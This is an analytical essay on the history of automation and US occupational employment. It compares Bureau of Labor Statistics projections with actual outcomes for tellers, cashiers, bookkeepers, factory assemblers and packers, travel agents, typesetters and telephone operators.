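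Whether tellers are good evidence that automation usually creates enough demand to save jobs depends heavily on what caused the branch expansion. If cheaper branches caused it, the same thing might happen wherever a machine cuts costs. If deregulation caused it, tellers benefited from a coincidence of timing, and other occupations can take little reassurance from the case. The arithmetic above gives a slight reason for caution, because Bessen's figures imply slightly fewer urban tellers even with deregulation and cheaper branches combined.

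### Why the protection ended

The number of tellers equals the number of bank branches times the average number of tellers per branch. As cash machines spread, tellers per branch fell while the number of branches rose. The number of branches peaked in 2010, according to LSU's *The Case of the Disappearing Bank Branches*, and both branches and tellers per branch have been falling since.

BLS counted 339,200 tellers in 2025, 39 percent fewer than in 2000, and projects 294,500 for 2035. The fall from the peak was probably larger. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, gives about 600,000 tellers for 2010, though its series doesn't match BLS's in earlier years. Some of the loss may come from changed job titles, since Bank of America, for example, had renamed its tellers "financial center client service representatives" by 2016. Renaming can't account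 for most of the loss, because branches were closing.

Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, argues that replacing workers takes more than automating their tasks. The history of the two machines supports him. A cash machine took over one of the teller's tasks but usually stood in or beside a branch, and customers still went inside to deposit cheques and sort out problems. A phone lets them do most of their banking without going to a branch. According to Brookings, the Check 21 Act of 2003 helped make phone cheque deposits possible. Once customers stop visiting branches, lower branch costs no longer give banks a reason to open more.

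Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *The Decline of Bank Branching*, found a less direct link between phones and closures. They explain branch openings and closings from 2001 to 2023 by what a branch earns from its depositors. A bank profits when customers leave money in accounts that pay less than the market rate. Financially sophisticated customers who bank online are quicker to move their money for a better rate, so a branch in their neighbourhood earns less. Existing banks tend to keep branches where depositors are less sensitive to rates. The pandemic then sped up closures by making people rely more on digital banking.

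Their results don't fully support the explanation that phones closed the branches. Both openings and closings were more common in places with sophisticated customers, because new banks find such customers easier to win. The timing of the peak is also hard to interpret, since 2010 came soon after both a financial crisis and the first iPhone. But a crisis alone would not explain why branches kept disappearing for more than a decade afterwards. A wave of mergers alone would not explain it either, because earlier mergers had cut the number of banks without cutting the number of branches.

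The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives two reasons for the projected decline in teller jobs. It expects fewer customers to visit branches, and it expects each branch to need fewer tellers as video kiosks let one teller serve several locations and improved cash machines issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes. However, the Chicago Fed's *Bank Branch Access in the Seventh District* (2026), which used mobile phone location data to track visits, concludes that branches remain important even as mobile and online banking become the dominant methods.

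### Cashiers and the bar-code scanner

In two separate evaluations of BLS projections, cashiers had the largest underestimate of any occupation, measured in jobs. BLS projected 1.11 million cashiers for 1980, and there were 1.55 million. It projected 2.61 million for 2000, and there were 3.29 million.

BLS expected bar-code readers to raise cashiers' productivity, so it projected that their number would grow by 13.2 percent between 1988 and 2000, slightly less than total employment. Their number actually grew by 42.4 percent, and cashiers gained almost a million jobs, more than any other occupation. Almost all of the error came from the staffing ratios, because shops and restaurants employed many more cashiers among their staff than BLS had expected. With the true staffing ratios, BLS would have missed by only 0.2 percent, but with the true industry totals it would still have missed by 20.5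 percent.

One reason may be that a scanner speeds up only part of the job. Cashiers also take payment, bag goods, deal with returns and answer questions. If a cashier spends 30 percent of the day entering prices and a scanner halves that time, it saves 15 percent of the day. The average saving across all shops is smaller if some have no scanner. A small shop that needs somebody at the till even on a quiet afternoon saves no staff time then.

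This would explain a small effect from scanners, but not a 17 percent rise in cashiers' share of all jobs. That rise probably came mostly from changes in how shops organised their work. Customers increasingly chose their own goods and dealt only with a cashier. BLS overestimated retail salespeople by 340,000, about half the number by which it underestimated cashiers. For the two occupations combined, it projected 7.18 million jobs and the actual number was 7.51 million, an error of 4.4 percent. The combined total grew by 22.3 percent, almost exactly as fast as employment overall.

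Alpert and Auyer explain the error in the projection for salespeople differently. They write that BLS expected discount retailers to reduce demand for salespeople and overestimated the effect. But their own figures show the reverse, since there were fewer salespeople in 2000 than BLS had projected.

Self-service also changed petrol stations, which had 168,000 fewer attendants in 2000 than in 1988 but still needed people to take payment. In 2025 they employed about 590,000 cashiers, 19 percent of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers*. A forecaster who considered only scanners' effect on cashiers would have missed these jobs, because they came from a change in attendants' work.

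Self-checkout then shifted scanning from cashiers to customers. *Disappearing Jobs* (2026), a bulletin from the trade association PIA West, reports that about 38 percent of grocery lanes were self-checkout in 2025. The bulletin is a weak source, because it also reports about a million cashiers where BLS counts three million, but the 38 percent share is plausible enough for a rough calculation. If one attendant watches four machines, and each machine replaces a staffed lane, the machines save three-quarters of the labour on those lanes. Food and drink shops employ 30 percent of cashiers, so the saving would be 0.38 × 0.75 × 0.30, or just under 9 percent of all cashiers' jobs.

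There were 3.11 million cashiers in 2025, about 6 percent fewer than in 2000. Total employment grew by 18 percent over the same period, so cashiers' share of all jobs fell by a fifth. On these assumptions, self-checkout in grocery shops could account for less than half of that fall. Online shopping must account for some of the rest. According to an April 2026 GlobeSt report on a column by the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch, e-commerce reduced retail employment by moving business away from shops, but added jobs in warehouses and delivery.

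BLS now expects retail sales to rise and cashiers' jobs to fall by 6 percent by 2035. As with tellers, demand for the product keeps growing but workers handle less of it. PIA West reports that a year earlier BLS projected a loss of about 313,000 jobs, or 10 percent, by 2034, and that it now projects a loss of about 200,000.

### Bookkeepers and accountants

Accounting software and spreadsheets arrived in most offices during the 1980s. Bookkeeping clerks had recorded each transaction by hand, copied it into the right accounts and added up the totals. Accounting software does the copying and adding once somebody has entered the transaction. Spreadsheets recalculate every figure that depends on a changed one, so an accountant can try ten versions of a budget in the time one used to take. According to GlobeSt, spreadsheets reduced demand for bookkeeping clerks and increased opportunities for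 accountants and analysts. A popular version of this claim is that spreadsheets turned bookkeepers into analysts.

The table uses Alpert and Auyer's figures for 1988 and 2000. The last column combines 2025 figures for clerks, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, with 2024 figures for accountants, from its *Accountants and Auditors*. Comparisons across 2000 are rough because the official job categories changed.

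| Jobs (thousands) | 1988 | 2000, projected | 2000, actual | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 2,252 | 2,272 | 2,125 | 1,532 |
| Accountants and auditors | 963 | 1,174 | 1,089 | 1,580 |
| Both | 3,215 | 3,446 | 3,214 | 3,112 |
| Accountants' share of both | 30% | 34% | 34% | 51% |

BLS projected that the number of clerks would grow by 0.9 percent, but it fell by 5.6 percent. It projected growth of 22.0 percent for accountants, whose number grew by 13.1 percent. Both employment projections were less than 8 percent too high, which is accurate by BLS's usual standards, and the errors came mainly from the staffing ratios. BLS correctly projected the shift from clerks to accountants but overestimated how many people firms would need in the two occupations by about 230,000.

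Between 1988 and 2000 clerks lost 127,000 jobs and accountants gained 126,000. These figures support the popular claim less than they seem to, because accountants' jobs grew more slowly than total employment, so spreadsheets can't have raised demand for accountants by much in those years. Accountants' jobs grew faster after 2000, rising by about 45 percent while clerks' jobs fell by 28 percent. The two occupations together have slightly fewer jobs than in 1988, although total employment is 44 percent higher.

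There is also little sign that the clerks became analysts. Budget analysts do work that is well suited to spreadsheets, yet their number fell from 62,000 to 61,000 between 1988 and 2000. The number of cost estimators fell by 3 percent. The number of management analysts more than doubled, from 130,000 to 313,000, but they mostly advise organisations on how to run themselves, and bookkeeping is not an obvious route into that work.

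Employment totals count jobs, so they don't show where individual clerks went. Large numbers of clerks are unlikely to have become accountants, because accountants typically need a bachelor's degree and clerks do not. The median accountant earned $83,680 in 2025, compared with $50,670 for the median clerk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that some clerks become accountants with experience and further education. More often, presumably, firms hired graduates for the new jobs and did not replace clerks who left.

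A milder claim, that the remaining clerks do more interesting work, is easier to believe. BLS expects clerks to take on "a more analytical and advisory role" as software handles the routine tasks, even as their number falls by another 6 percent by 2035.

### What forecasters could have known

By 1982 it was known that growing demand could outweigh the effect of automation on employment. Carey and Kasunic had just shown that the numbers of tellers and cashiers both grew far more than BLS had projected in the 1970s, when the cashless society was already a familiar prediction. A forecaster could have concluded that banks and shops might keep hiring, but not for how long. If the growth rates of the 1970s had continued from 1988, there would have been about 1.4 million tellers in 2000, two and a half times the actual number, and 4.8 million cashiers, 46 percent more than the actual number.

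The number of bank branches was a better guide to future teller employment than past growth in teller jobs. State laws on branching were public, and forecasters could have asked how many more branches banks would open once the law allowed it, though this was awkward for BLS, which assumed that laws would stay much the same. The later decline in teller jobs was harder to foresee in 1988, when nobody could have known that customers would bank on their phones. By the early 2010s, forecasters could see that the number of branches had stopped growing and that smartphones were spreading. Either fact was a better warning of the decline than the number of tellers.

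The useful evidence for forecasting cashier employment was the spread of self-service in shops, which had been under way for decades. BLS had already underestimated the number of cashiers once, but its analysts still gave a good deal of weight to the scanner, perhaps because a new machine is easier to notice than a gradual change in how people shop.

The forecast that cash machines would replace up to 75 percent of tellers has not come true after more than fifty years. There were between 225,000 and 300,000 tellers in 1970, depending on the source, and there are about 339,000 now. If the BLS projection for 2035 is right, the number will fall back to roughly its level when the machines were new.

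## Factory and warehouse jobs: where automation was overestimated

BLS overestimated how much bar-code scanners would affect the number of cashiers, and it made the same mistake on a larger scale with factory and warehouse jobs. Forecasters wrote a great deal about robots in the 1980s. In 1989, BLS expected automation to cut the number of electronic equipment assemblers by more than two-fifths by 2000, but the number grew.

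### The robot forecasts of the early 1980s

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that moves parts or tools through a set sequence of motions. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, put the number in the United States at about 200 in 1970 and nearly 5,500 at the end of 1981. News magazines ran cover stories on the robot "revolution", and some predictions were far out of proportion to the number of machines. The futurists Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole expected as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Newsweek printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be building robots, more than the American car industry then employed. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, pointed out that even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots by 1990, which would have meant ten technicians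 for each robot under Cetron and O'Toole's prediction.

Ayres and Miller, at Carnegie Mellon University, asked firms in the robot industry's trade association what share of the jobs in each occupation robots could do. Sixteen replied. On average, they estimated that robots already on sale could do 27 percent of welders' jobs, 16 percent of packagers' and 10 percent of assemblers'. For robots with a rudimentary sense of sight or touch, the figures were 49, 41 and 30 percent. The firms disagreed widely, with estimates of the share of packagers' jobs that the more capable robots could do ranging from 2 to 70 percent. Ayres and Miller extrapolated the averages to all manufacturing and concluded that robots could eventually replace between one and three million of its eight million operatives, including assemblers.

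This measures exposure, and Ayres and Miller gave no number of robots or lost jobs for 1990. They thought the change would take at least 20 years and that robots could conceivably replace almost all factory operatives by 2025, but the United States still has nearly two million assemblers.

Hunt and Hunt first estimated how many robots firms were likely to buy. General Motors, for example, planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990. They combined such plans with interviews and earlier forecasts to estimate the number of robots for each use, such as welding or loading machines, in the car industry and in the rest of manufacturing. In total, they forecast 50,000 to 100,000 robots in 1990, up from about 6,800 at the end of 1982. The range is wide because small differences in annual growth compound. Over eight years, 6,800 robots become about 55,000 at 30 percent growth a year and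 about 100,000 at 40 percent.

The forecast assumed that a robot does the work of one person per shift and that factories would run their robots for two shifts a day. On those assumptions, robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990, including 15 to 20 percent of welders' jobs and 27 to 37 percent of painters' jobs in the car industry. A job counted as eliminated if a robot took over the work, even if the firm kept the worker. The forecast also estimated that 4.6 million factory jobs would disappear between 1978 and 1990 if output per worker in manufacturing kept growing by 2.1 percent a year and total output stayed the same. Robots would account for 2 to 4 percent of that loss.

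Hunt and Hunt also collected forecasts of the number of robots in 1990 from the trade association, two investment analysts (Paul Aron and Laura Conigliaro), a University of Michigan survey of experts, and Joseph Engelberger, who ran the largest American robot maker. The actual number was roughly 40,000, although industry counts differ by several thousand and depend on the definition of a robot.

| Forecast | US robots in 1990 | Multiple of the actual number |
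|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 1.9–2.5 |
| Aron | about 95,000 | 2.4 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 3.1 |
| University of Michigan survey | 150,000 | 3.8 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 3.8 |

Every forecast was too high, but Hunt and Hunt's lower figure came closest. They had good reasons to expect slower growth than the others did. One was that numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following programmed instructions, made up only 3 to 4 percent of the country's metal-cutting machines 25 years after coming on the market. Another was that the robot itself was usually less than 40 percent of the cost of installing one, so cheaper robots would not make installation much cheaper. Firms also wanted their money back within two or three years, and few engineers knew how to make the robots work.

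The Office of Technology Assessment's *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984) drew on case studies, factory visits and interviews, and cited the two earlier studies for estimates of lost jobs instead of making its own. OTA concluded that the change in employment "will not be precipitous", and that demand for a factory's products usually affects employment there far more than technology does. OTA expected larger effects in the 1990s and thought assemblers and the people who move materials around a factory might be especially vulnerable in the long run.

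### The projections for 2000

In February 1989, *Reason*'s *Will They Do Windows?* reported that fears of robots making workers obsolete had so far been overdone. That November, BLS published its projections for 2000, which included steep declines in assembly and packing jobs. The table uses Alpert and Auyer's figures.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1988 | Projected change | Actual change | Absolute percent error | Error with true industry totals |
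|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronic assemblers | 237,000 | −43.6% | +4.0% | 45.8% | 50.5% |
| Precision electrical and electronic assemblers | 161,000 | −43.8% | +21.8% | 53.9% | 60.1% |
| Hand packers | 635,000 | −11.8% | +60.5% | 45.1% | 41.8% |
| Packaging machine operators | 286,000 | −11.4% | +34.4% | 34.1% | 32.4% |
| Welders and cutters | 325,000 | −5.0% | +14.1% | 16.7% | 11.5% |

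BLS got the direction of change wrong for all five occupations. It had expected hand packers to have the fourth-largest job loss of any occupation, but they gained 384,000 jobs. BLS usually errs by projecting too little change, but for the assemblers, at least, it had projected a very large one. The errors came from the staffing ratios. Knowing how fast each industry would grow would have helped little, and for the assemblers it would have made the projection worse, as the last column shows.

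The two groups of electronics assemblers had 398,000 jobs in 1988, and BLS expected them to lose 173,000. At Hunt and Hunt's rate of two jobs per robot, cutting that many would have taken about 87,000 robots, twice as many as the whole country had in 1990. Electronics factories also used specialised machines that nobody counted as robots, so the projection was not impossible, but it assumed much faster automation than anyone had yet seen.

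### Why people kept assembling and packing

Ayres and Miller had described the main technical obstacle in 1981. Robots needed every detail of a task specified in advance. Picking a standard part out of a bin is "trivially easy" for a person, but a robot has to detect where the part is, which way up it is, and whether it is damaged. Very few factory robots had any sensors for this.

The robots of the 1980s were good at spot welding and spray painting car bodies, which arrive in the same position every time, but packers may handle a different object every few minutes. According to Hunt and Hunt, an assembly robot would have had to put together perhaps 8 to 16 parts without a mistake for 14 hours a day.

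The same obstacle limited robots' effect on welders as a whole. In 1980 the car industry employed only about 41,000 of the 401,000 welders and flame cutters in manufacturing. If robots had replaced a fifth of those 41,000, the high end of Hunt and Hunt's range, the manufacturing total would have fallen by 2 percent. OTA noted that many welders in other industries did arc welding, which joins metal along a seam, in batches too small to justify a robot.

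Some robots did not pay for themselves even in car factories. OTA quotes a Chrysler executive on a robot that painted the inside of minivans. The robot replaced one man and would never recover its cost, but the company bought it because the job was the most miserable in the plant.

Alpert and Auyer attribute the errors for packers and other manual workers to overestimating automation. That can explain why the predicted decline did not happen, but not why the number of hand packers grew almost three times as fast as total employment. Without any effect from machines, packers' jobs would probably have grown about as fast as other jobs, so something must also have increased the amount of packing.

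Growth in the volume of goods is the most likely cause. Suppose a factory has 80 people making a product and 20 packing it by hand. If new machines double what each production worker makes and the factory sells twice as much, it still needs 80 production workers but now needs 40 packers, who go from a fifth of the staff to a third. Automating production has created packing jobs. Something similar was happening across the country. Between 1988 and 2000, American factories raised their output by roughly half with slightly fewer workers.

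The occupations that handled the packed boxes also grew faster than BLS expected. The number of shipping and receiving clerks rose by 91.5 percent against a projected 10.4 percent, and the number of truck drivers by 28.0 percent against 15.4 percent. The number of packaging machine operators grew along with the number of hand packers. If machines had been displacing hand packers, operators should have gained at the hand packers' expense.

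Temporary workers may also have misled the forecasters. Employment in temporary-help agencies more than doubled during the 1990s, and agencies that had mostly supplied office staff sent more people to factories and warehouses. When a factory starts hiring some of its packers through an agency, they count as the agency's employees, so the factory's staffing ratio for packers falls. An analyst who attributes the fall to automation will project it to continue, and will undercount packers unless the agency's staffing ratio for packers is raised to match. Alpert and Auyer attribute some of the errors in staffing ratios to these agencies but do not measure the agencies' effect on packers.

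Reclassification is a weaker explanation. Statisticians could have inflated the number of packers by moving people out of the closest category, hand movers of freight and stock. But that group ended up only 47,000 below its projection, while BLS underestimated hand packers by 459,000. Even if every missing mover had been reclassified as a packer, this would explain about a tenth of the error. Statisticians could also have moved electronics assemblers between the two groups, but both grew.

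### Machine tools, where BLS expected too little

BLS did not overestimate automation in every factory job. Three groups of metalworkers, who ran lathes, drills and other cutting machines, had 293,000 jobs in 1988. BLS expected them to lose about 20,000 jobs, but they lost 73,000. Over the same years, jobs running numerically controlled machines rose from 64,000 to 86,000, while BLS had projected 70,000. Some of the other metalworkers probably moved to machines that combine several operations, where employment grew by 18,000. Total employment in all these groups fell by about 7 percent.

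The work suited automation because the operator clamps the metal in place and the machine repeats a programmed cut, without having to recognise or pick up awkward objects. The technology was also more than thirty years old by 1988. BLS therefore underestimated an old technology that had spread more slowly than earlier forecasters expected, and overestimated newer ones that were still unproven in factories.

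### Sewing machine operators and imports

The forecast for garment sewing machine operators erred in the opposite direction from the one for packers. BLS projected that the number of operators would fall by 14.3 percent, from 620,000 to 531,000. It fell by 52.2 percent, to 297,000, a larger loss of jobs than in any other occupation except typists.

The error for sewing machine operators came mainly from the forecast for the clothing industry. BLS would have missed by 14.3 percent instead of 79.2 percent if it had known how many people clothing manufacturers would employ. It expected the industry's employment to fall by 1.5 percent a year, or 17 percent over 12 years. Employment actually fell by about 6 percent a year, or 52 percent over the period, almost exactly the same as the operators' loss.

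One would expect that if the factories closed or moved abroad. A machine that replaced sewers, but not cutters or managers, would have reduced sewers' share of the workforce much more. But better equipment throughout a factory can also cut the whole industry's employment, so this is not proof. Alpert and Auyer say that BLS correctly expected production to move overseas, cheap imports to increase and new machinery to save labour, but underestimated their combined effect. They do not say how much of the loss each caused.

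Robots' difficulty with cloth is another reason to blame imports. Ayres and Miller had listed fitting pieces of cloth together as hard to automate because the material changes shape during the work. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) still ranks sewing machine operators second among 774 occupations for work that future robots might take over, but its scale does not account for what today's robots can do.

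BLS expected the number of skilled shoe and leather workers to stay at about 32,000, but it fell to 20,000. The forecast was off by 57.5 percent, but would have been off by only 10.6 percent if BLS had known the true industry employment totals.

Forecasters had some warning of job losses from trade. OTA's chapter includes estimates of how trade affected job opportunities in each industry between 1964 and 1975. Clothing had the largest net loss, about 103,000 job opportunities, and shoes had the fourth largest. A forecaster who considered only what machines could do would have rated sewing one of the safer factory jobs, though it was already one of the most exposed to foreign competition.

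### Assemblers and packers after 2000

Both occupations did shrink after 2000, though new job categories make the comparison rough. The number of electronics assemblers fell from 443,000 in 2000 to about 180,000 in 2010, below the 225,000 that BLS had forecast for 2000. The number of hand packers fell from about a million to somewhat under 700,000 over the same period, still well above the 560,000 that BLS had forecast for 2000.

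The fall in assembler jobs is weak evidence that the BLS forecast was right but early, because much of it came from the shrinking of the whole computer and electronics industry. Employment in that industry fell from about 1.8 million to 1.1 million over the same decade. If assemblers had kept their share of the industry's jobs, about 265,000 would have been left. The industry's decline therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the lost assembler jobs, and changes in how factories staffed their work account for the rest. Some of the industry's decline came from rising productivity, so the two-thirds figure is not an exact measure of the effect of trade. But the decade began with a slump in electronics and China's entry to the World Trade Organization, and a good deal of assembly work moved to Asia.

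Economists have estimated the effects of trade and robots by comparing parts of the US whose industries were more or less exposed to each. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to imports from China. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and others later estimated that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing.

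Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied robots in a similar way, using the robot industry's counts of robots in 19 industries. They found that each robot added between 1990 and 2007 eliminated about 3.3 jobs nationally. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* reports that the added robots also lowered wages by roughly 0.4 percent. Acemoglu told Robohub that the results do not support the prediction that robots will take all jobs, but do imply that automation is "a real force to be grappled with".

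By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot, the roughly 40,000 robots of 1990 would have eliminated about 130,000 jobs, which is within Hunt and Hunt's forecast of 100,000 to 200,000. Hunt and Hunt expected too many robots and, on this evidence, too few lost jobs per robot. The match is only suggestive, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure covers later robots and includes jobs lost elsewhere in the economy, such as in shops that served factory workers.

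The same figure implies that it would have taken at least 600,000 robots to eliminate as many jobs as Chinese competition did between 1999 and 2011, more than American factories have ever had. Automation as a whole eliminated more jobs than the robot figures imply, because the robot counts leave out other machines, such as those that place components on circuit boards. Even so, the forecast for electronics assemblers seems to have been wrong rather than early, since the later decline in those jobs appears to be due mostly to trade. Employment of hand packers has not declined even that much. Their work is harder to send abroad because orders have to be packed near the customer, and it is hard to automate because it still requires picking up one unfamiliar object after another.

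## Travel agents, typesetters and telephone operators: declines that forecasters missed

BLS expected the numbers of travel agents, typesetting machine operators and switchboard operators to grow between 1988 and 2000, but all three shrank. This was the opposite of its mistake with assemblers and packers, whose numbers grew although it expected machines to reduce them. The three declines were among the 74 that its projections for 2000 missed. Computers contributed to each, but a forecaster in 1988 could have known much more about some of these technologies than others. Desktop publishing, which took over typesetters' work, had been on sale since 1985, whereas there were no websites yet for booking travel.

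The table uses Alpert and Auyer's figures, including their reruns with the true industry totals and the true staffing ratios.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1988 | Projected change | Actual change | Absolute percent error | Error with true industry totals | Error with true staffing ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | 142,000 | +54.1% | −6.2% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 0.4% |
| Typesetting machine operators | 39,000 | +14.3% | −66.3% | 238.8% | 186.4% | 14.2% |
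| Compositors and typesetters | 26,000 | −4.8% | −49.4% | 88.2% | 65.0% | 12.9% |
| Switchboard operators | 254,000 | +24.3% | −11.4% | 40.2% | 34.2% | 8.0% |
| Central office operators | 43,000 | −14.9% | −39.4% | 40.4% | 74.1% | 19.4% |
| Directory assistance operators | 33,000 | −20.6% | −20.4% | 0.2% | 23.6% | 19.2% |
| Drafters | 319,000 | +12.2% | −7.3% | 21.0% | 25.1% | 6.3% |

### Travel agents

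In 1988 a traveller who wanted to compare fares usually had to ask an agent, who looked them up on a reservation terminal. BLS expected business travel and household incomes to rise, and ranked travel agents twelfth among the occupations it expected to grow fastest. Alpert and Auyer found that both assumptions were correct, but BLS had not anticipated that people would use the internet to find and book trips themselves.

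Growth in other jobs confirms that travel boomed. The number of reservation and ticket agents, many of whom work for airlines, rose from 133,000 to 230,000, or 73.1 percent, while BLS had projected 27.8 percent. BLS would have missed by only 6.2 percent if it had known how much the industries that employ these agents would grow.

But the web probably explains only part of the error for travel agents. The first large booking sites opened in 1996, when steady growth at the projected rate would have brought the number of agents to about 190,000. Alpert and Auyer's figure for 2000 reflects only about two years of online booking, because they used staffing ratios from 1998. To account for the whole error, the web would have had to eliminate about 30 percent of agents' jobs in those two years, when only about a quarter of American households had an internet connection.

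So the number of agents was probably already well below the path BLS had projected before 1996. The industries that employed them grew about as BLS expected, but agents' share of the jobs fell. That is more consistent with each agent being able to handle more bookings than with customers leaving the agencies, though the same industries also included tour operators. Airlines began capping agents' commissions in 1995, which gave agencies another reason to economise on staff. Nobody could have predicted the caps in 1988, but agents were already using reservation computers by then.

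A forecaster in 1988 could also have imagined home booking, because American Airlines had let people with home computers book flights through dial-up services since the mid-1980s. But few people had a modem, and the two best-known American experiments with shopping and news on home terminals had closed in 1986, so the evidence suggested that the public did not want such services.

Most of the decline in travel agent jobs came after 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* reports 61,500 jobs in 2025, 54 percent fewer than in 2000, and projects a gain of 100 by 2035. The median agent earned $50,160 in 2025, close to the median for all workers.

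### Typesetters and drafters

Typesetting machine operators keyed text into machines that produced columns of type, and compositors arranged the type into pages. The two groups had 65,000 jobs in 1988. BLS expected them to have 70,000 in 2000, but they had 26,000. Its percentage error for the machine operators was the largest of the 338 occupations that Alpert and Auyer scored, though it amounted to only 31,000 jobs.

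Alpert and Auyer do not explain this error. The most likely cause is desktop publishing, software for laying out pages on a personal computer and printing them on a laser printer. Authors who wrote on a computer had already typed the text, so nobody needed to retype it, and a designer or editor could arrange it in columns. The finished pages still needed printing and binding, and the number of press and bindery operators grew by about 12 percent. Even if BLS had used the true industry totals, its staffing ratios would have projected about 38,000 typesetting machine operators, almost as many as in 1988.

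Some of the work moved to desktop publishers, an occupation that had no category of its own in 1988. BLS counted about 38,000 of them in 2000. Together with the remaining typesetters, that makes 64,000, almost the same as the number of typesetters in 1988. This rough match suggests that much of the work survived under another title for a while. BLS then again overestimated how long page layout would remain a separate job. It projected that the number of desktop publishers would grow by two-thirds by 2010, but the number fell below 25,000, probably because writers and designers increasingly laid out their own pages.

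No later count exists for typesetters alone, because the classification introduced in 2000 merged them into a wider group of prepress technicians.

Drafters, who turn engineers' and architects' designs into technical drawings, had a similar but milder decline. BLS projected that their number would grow by 12.2 percent, but it fell by 7.3 percent, to 296,000. Drafting software for personal computers had been on sale since 1982, so BLS could have foreseen at least some of this. BLS also projected 19.8 percent growth in the number of mechanical engineers, which instead fell by 0.7 percent, so there may have been less design work to draw up than BLS expected. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, list drafters among the US occupations that declined sharply between 1984 and 2016.

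### Telephone operators

Machines had been replacing telephone operators for decades. According to *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, telephone operation was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the 1920s. Between 1920 and 1940, telephone companies mechanised exchanges serving more than half the US network, which replaced most of the local operators' work.

The operators who remained in 1988 included switchboard operators, who answered and routed calls for hotels, hospitals and companies; central office operators, who worked for telephone companies and connected calls that customers could not dial themselves; and directory assistance operators, who looked up numbers.

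BLS projected that switchboard operators would gain 62,000 jobs, but they lost 29,000. Firms had been able to buy voice mail since about 1980 and to give employees direct numbers for even longer, so callers could reach someone or leave a message without an operator. A forecaster could have foreseen the decline just by expecting more firms to adopt equipment already on sale. Receptionists may also have taken over some switchboards, since their employment grew by 64.5 percent, compared with a projected 39.8 percent.

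BLS did expect telephone companies to employ fewer operators. Its projection for directory assistance operators was almost exact, but only because two errors cancelled. BLS expected telephone companies to cut more jobs overall than they did, and it probably also overestimated the share of the remaining jobs that directory assistance operators would hold, as it did for central office operators. With the true industry totals, its staffing ratios would have given about 45,000 central office operators, which is more than there were in 1988 and well above the actual figure of 26,000.

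Vault's *Telephone Operators*, an undated careers guide, lists about 69,900 switchboard operators and 4,740 telephone company operators. It also cites a government projection of rapid decline through 2029, so the counts are probably from around 2019. If so, the number of switchboard operators had fallen about 69 percent since 2000, and the number of telephone company operators about 91 percent.

### The telephone and insurance forecasts of 1979

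The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had studied telephone operators' work closely ten years before it published *Technology and Labor in Five Industries* (1979). That report put telephone industry employment at 992,400 in 1978 and projected growth of 1.0 percent a year to 1990, which gives about 1.12 million jobs. Employment instead fell to roughly 900,000 in 1990, so the projection was more than a fifth too high.

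Technology was not the only reason. In 1984 an antitrust settlement broke up the Bell System, which had run 82 percent of the country's telephones, and its successors faced more competition. BLS had written that the effects of competition were unknown, but it had also reported that some people in the industry expected competition to keep employment below its 1970s peak. Their expectation was closer to the 1990 outcome than BLS's own projection.

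The number of telephone operators had been falling since the mid-1950s, but BLS thought that growing demand might end the decline in the 1980s. Some people in the industry, it reported, expected an increase unless a new technology appeared soon. Yet BLS described technology that was already replacing operators. An electronic console raised their output on long-distance calls by about 25 percent and served about 75 percent of telephones. Another device answered calls to disconnected numbers with a computer-assembled voice, and coin telephones would soon calculate charges without an operator.

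The forecast was weakest on demand. Long-distance calls were growing by about 9 percent a year. If operators had handled a constant share of them, that growth would have offset a 25 percent gain in operators' output in less than three years. But customers dialled more and more calls themselves, so demand for calls could grow quickly without increasing demand for operators.

BLS correctly expected less work installing telephones, noting that customers were starting to buy telephones in shops and plug them in at home without an installer. The number of telephone installers and repairers fell by 52.6 percent between 1988 and 2000, more than the 19.8 percent that BLS by then expected. Its forecasts for line installers and repairers were worse. In 1979 it thought that new transmission equipment might reduce their number, and in 1989 it projected a fall of 21.3 percent by 2000. The number of telephone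 and cable television line installers instead rose by 62.5 percent, while households were adding cable television and internet connections.

BLS gave no figure for insurance in 1990, but it expected clerical jobs to grow more slowly than total insurance employment up to 1985. This was reasonable, since the clerical share of finance jobs had already begun to fall. BLS also listed the tasks that insurers were computerising, including claims processing and underwriting (deciding whether to insure someone and at what price). Ten years later, BLS projected that the number of underwriters would rise by 29.4 percent by 2000, but it fell by 6.4 percent. The number of claims clerks rose by 56.4 percent, five times as much as projected. Forecasters therefore could not tell which jobs would shrink just from knowing that insurers were computerising both tasks.

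### Which declines were foreseeable?

A machine can be on sale for decades without changing employment much. The 1979 bulletin describes continuous mixing, introduced in bakeries in the 1950s, which let one or two workers produce as much dough as six or seven had before. Most bakeries did not adopt it, because it was profitable only in large plants and some customers disliked the texture of the bread. BLS also described two new ways to carry long-distance calls, fibre optic cable and an underground tube for radio waves. Telephone companies adopted the cable and abandoned the tube.

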